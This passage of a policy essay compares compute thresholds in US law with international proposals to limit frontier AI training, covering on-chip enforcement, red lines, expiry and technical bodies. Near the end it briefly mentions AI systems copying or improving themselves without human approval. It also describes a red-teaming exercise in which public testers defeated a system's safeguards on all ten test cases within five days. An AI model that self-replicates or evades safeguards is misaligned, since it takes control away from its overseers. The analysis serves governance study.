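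Industry preference can explain why American lawmakers chose 10^26 over 10^25. By Epoch's count, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered about eighteen models, while 10^26 covers three. Industry groups opposed SB 53 or asked for changes, and the amendments mostly went their way. But the large developers gained little from the revenue test, since they all easily exceed its limit, and would have gained more from a threshold of 10^27. The amendments spared smaller companies, which a revenue test does more precisely than a higher compute threshold.

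Copying, the wish for uniform rules, and industry pressure against a lower number are probably enough to explain why the number has survived. This explanation doesn't require lawmakers to have anchored their judgment of the risk on 10^26, and nothing in the committee's analyses suggests that they made such a judgment. The record covers only three years, and the number was easy to keep because it imposed fairly light duties on a handful of companies. A ceiling that stopped those companies from training larger models would give them a much stronger reason to fight over it.

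When American lawmakers made changes, they kept the most visible number, the compute threshold, and altered the revenue test, the treatment of distilled models and the way compute is counted. Delegates at the Washington naval conference similarly kept the 5:5:3 ratio and altered the tonnages. A legislature needs an argument for a new compute threshold, but it can exempt small companies with little explanation. California will soon have a chance to reopen the main number, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

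## Proposals for international AI limits: bound or baseline

Governments have not yet signed an international limit on AI training, so there are no later negotiations to study. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts to reach an agreement as still at a very early stage. It reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Scher and colleagues cite a late-2025 statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

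The United States and China share one limit on AI. As Scher and colleagues note, they agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement sets no number and does not limit training. To limit training, negotiators would have to start from written proposals, which differ on what happens to the first number if the parties later disagree.

### Three proposals and their own first numbers

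Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the ceiling of 10^24 operations stays in force unless the United States and China agree to change it. A government that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. It would therefore lose the hardware it needed to train above the limit.

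Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they sketch a hypothetical path in stages. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development, then notify each other of training runs above agreed thresholds, and only later negotiate a ban. The first agreed number would therefore be a trigger threshold for notification. Negotiators might later reuse it as the ceiling, even if it was a poor choice for a ban, much as the Americans and British carried the battleship ratio over to cruisers in the naval talks.

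Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a compute ceiling, and asks when they should relax it. A new organisation would spend the first five years working out conditions for raising the ceiling, which would then rise in steps. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they could not agree on an extension either, the agreement would presumably lapse, because its normal term is five years.

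Finke therefore expects later rounds to loosen the limit. Better training methods would already have loosened it in effect, by a factor of 243 over the five years if efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume. Finke acknowledges that such a ceiling would not pause AI development.

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a different kind of agreement, in which each chip would carry a small processor that could prove what the chip had computed or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Governments would have to decide which chips need this processor and how large a cluster of chips without it may be. Aarne and Petrie write that governments would need to renegotiate these thresholds continuously, tightening them if inspections worked badly or AI proved more dangerous than expected, and loosening them in the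 opposite case. The processors could not stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without them. If talks failed, the old thresholds would presumably last only as long as each such country chose to observe them.

Every major power would have to sign each update to the rules stored on the chips, and each update would expire after, for example, three months. Without a new one, the chips would lock down or allow only a basic set of uses. A majority of the major powers could extend the old rules, so that no single government could trigger these restrictions by refusing to sign.

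| Proposal | First number | Who can change it | What applies without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | ceiling of 10^24 operations | United States and China, by consensus | the old ceiling |
| Finke | compute ceiling, no figure named | the parties, on proposals from a new organisation | a two-year extension if they agree on one, otherwise no limit |
| Aarne and Petrie, chip thresholds | no figure named | governments, in continuing talks | presumably whatever each chip-making country chooses |
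| Aarne and Petrie, rules on chips | no figure named | all major powers together | the old rules if enough of them extend these, otherwise lockdown or basic uses |

The last row is unusual because a failure to agree can leave a stricter rule than the one before. The prospect of a stricter rule would push governments toward a deal, but the rule would do the most harm to those with the most AI chips, which would give the others leverage over them. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a government that had secretly found a way around the rules could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign any update.

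One proposal is to permanently guarantee some uses, such as small computations and running models that authorities have confirmed to be safe. This would protect users from abuse, but it would also limit how far later negotiations could tighten the rules. If a guaranteed model turned out to be dangerous, negotiators could not withdraw the permission.

### The fear that an early line will be wrong and hard to move

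Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked about red lines, defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One who had left a leading AI company said setting them too early "could handicap beneficial development", while lines set too late would be useless. A researcher still at such a company thought any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might cross it without much happening. Another considered fixed lines too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

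Five of the 25 interviewees clearly preferred transparency, for example through mandatory reporting. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how common each view is.

These researchers worried that a limit would be too strict, too late or unable to adapt, but a first limit could also be too weak and then block a stricter one. Supporters of a complete nuclear test ban raised this objection to the 1974 threshold. For AI, the strongest argument for the objection draws on Scher and colleagues' case against waiting. They point out that once a developer has trained a model that is dangerous to use, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments must also control who runs the model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 operations, and developers had openly released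 many of them. Lowering the limit later would not recall released models, so the effects of setting the first limit ten times too high may last even after governments correct it.

Waiting for a better limit leaves no limit in the meantime. Scher and colleagues expect delay to spread AI chips more widely and make secret facilities more likely, so a strict agreement would be harder to verify in five years than now. A loose ceiling could preserve the option of a strict one if it came with a register of large chip clusters. The fear of starting with a weak limit is most reasonable when the ceiling comes with no inspections, because it would not preserve that option.

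### The hope that an agreed minimum will grow

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that early structures will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". A company that must tell its government about a large training run could later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval. Reports on data centres could lead to audits and then inspections. Internationally, cooperation between national institutes that test AI models could grow into an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries would have to accept the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips.

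The strongest case for starting with a modest limit is that the first agreement can help governments tighten the rule later, even if the limit itself is poorly chosen. It can supply the two things they need, people who can measure compliance and something to withhold from those who refuse. The Montreal Protocol kept its base year and its procedure for adjusting cuts after governments had abandoned the original 50 percent cut.

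The tightening in Belfield's account applies mainly to the duties. The compute threshold is meant to rise over time, so that it covers only a few of the largest systems. A first threshold could therefore be a baseline for stricter duties even if the threshold only rose. American lawmakers have similarly kept 10^26 while changing the conditions around it.

Sceptics can answer that governments also dismantle first steps. In September 2024, Belfield counted Executive Order 14110 among the foundations, and Trump revoked it four months later. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades, as the nuclear ones did, while Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If those forecasts are roughly right, a regime that tightens as slowly as nuclear agreements did would arrive too late, even if every round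 built on the last. People who expect slower AI progress have much less reason to mind a weak start.

The two camps may agree more on the first step than on the principle. Some of the sceptical researchers prefer reporting, which resembles the notification stage that Scher and colleagues place before a ban. Belfield also starts with notification. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems to themselves, and reporting would be more valuable if they are right. The camps still disagree on whether governments should set a ceiling at the same time.

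### A stated end goal

Negotiators can write into the agreement what the limit is for and when it should end. Later delegations can then measure a proposal against that goal, which competes with the old limit as a reference point. The 1974 test treaty gave its parties such a goal by committing them to work toward a complete ban.

Finke examined eight agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none included criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest several such criteria for AI, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. But the agreement they drafted has unlimited duration, and they leave open the exact conditions for ending it.

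The drawback is that the parties must agree on why they want a limit. A government that fears rogue AI and one that fears mass unemployment could sign the same ceiling without settling that question. Companies would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition without serving its purpose. Finke gives the example of a rule that relaxes the limit after a period without AI accidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident, and a safe record under the limit is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

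It also matters whether the goal is to raise or lower the ceiling. If the text lists only conditions for relaxing it, each review will presumably focus on whether the parties have met them, and a delegation that wants a lower ceiling will have to bring that up itself.

### Expiry or continuation

Besides removing the old limit as the fallback, an expiry date has two drawbacks, Finke points out. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing for larger training runs, so governments might have to restrict the preparations as well. Everyone with an interest in the outcome also knows when to lobby.

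The rules for leaving have a similar effect. Finke would let a government withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. This is meant to let the parties stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly catches up. However, a government that could plausibly claim such an event could escape the limit within four months, and could threaten to do so in any round of negotiations. The draft by Scher and colleagues weakens this threat by making a departing government give up its chips. But fewer governments may then sign, because states have reason to avoid agreements they cannot leave when their assessment changes.

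As a compromise, the limit could expire unless a majority renews it, as Aarne and Petrie propose for the rules on chips. They acknowledge that this arrangement is fragile when few powers vote. With three, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

### Cuts fixed in advance

If an agreement includes a schedule of cuts, its ceiling falls unless the parties agree otherwise. Scher and colleagues include no such schedule, but their figures show that lowering the ceiling would create a monitoring problem that has little to do with bargaining. Their draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Such a cluster would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations, which makes secret violations impractical. If the ceiling fell to 10^23, the same cluster could reach it in 73 days, and governments would have to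 monitor clusters of two chips to restore the two-year margin. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and chose 16 partly because lower limits become less and less feasible.

A tenfold cut could therefore be unenforceable even if every government agreed to it. The trigger threshold would also have to be lowered. If the ceiling fell threefold each year, it would reach the draft's 10^22 trigger after a little more than four years.

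Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research into better training methods, their remedy for drift, is controversial and normally a bad idea. They also point out that progress can come in jumps, which a schedule would not account for. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is about two years of ordinary progress, so one invention of this size would undo two years of threefold cuts.

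### Updates by a technical body

Experts who publish a recommended number give delegations a new focal point, as the mediator's suggestion did in Schelling's experiment. If their number also takes effect automatically, it replaces the old limit as the fallback. Governments are unlikely to grant experts that much power. Finke expects them to see an expert council with the final word as a loss of sovereignty, since the council might be more or less cautious than they are. Finke's proposal therefore gives the new organisation only the right to propose limits.

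The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further, but its rules treat tightening and loosening differently. An emergency cut to the threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The technical body can also authorise training above the ceiling for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and these exemptions stand unless a council member vetoes them. Exemptions for harmless uses make a strict ceiling easier to accept, but over several years the list could grow while the ceiling stayed at 10^24. Drafters could reduce this effect by giving each exemption an expiry date.

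### A line at zero or at a number

Schelling's argument that "none" is easier to hold than "some" favours a complete ban, which also leaves negotiators less to tighten in later rounds. Field and colleagues quote one well-known candidate from a statement agreed in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Governments can accept such a ban most easily before anyone depends on the banned activity. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prohibiting a technology in advance.

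A limit of zero works only if people can recognise the first violation. One researcher told Field and colleagues that all AI development includes some automated improvement, even in the software that translates code for the chips. Another expected AI to take over AI research gradually. If so, developers could exceed the limit without any event that other governments could point to. The parties would then have to decide how much automation is too much, as they would with a limit above zero, but without having agreed on a unit.

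Scher and colleagues combine a fixed purpose with a number that inspectors can check. The first article of their draft agreement bans superintelligence altogether, and a compute ceiling sets how far from it developers must stay. Because the ceiling has to leave a margin for error, it also stops developers from training some harmless models.

### Measuring ability or computation

A limit on what a system can do would not weaken as training methods improve. Finke gives examples such as AI that can copy itself or carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and suggests that such a limit, if accurate, might not need conditions for relaxing it. Negotiators would then have less reason to reopen the first limit, and an outdated number would be less likely to hold back later limits.

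Aarne and Petrie think drift matters less than critics of compute thresholds suppose. Better methods help large developers as well as small ones, so those with the most computing power would stay ahead and could use their systems to counter threats from weaker models. On this view, governments need to control only the frontier, and the compute threshold can rise as it advances. The argument is weaker for dangers that are hard to defend against, which Scher and colleagues say might include biological weapons.

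A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, and a capability limit is also hard to define precisely. One researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it corresponds to the risk it is meant to address.

Safeguards are also difficult to test. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whether a system passes such a test depends on how many people try to defeat it and for how long. An agreement that measured ability or safety would have to set both numbers, and negotiators in later rounds would then have to keep or change them.
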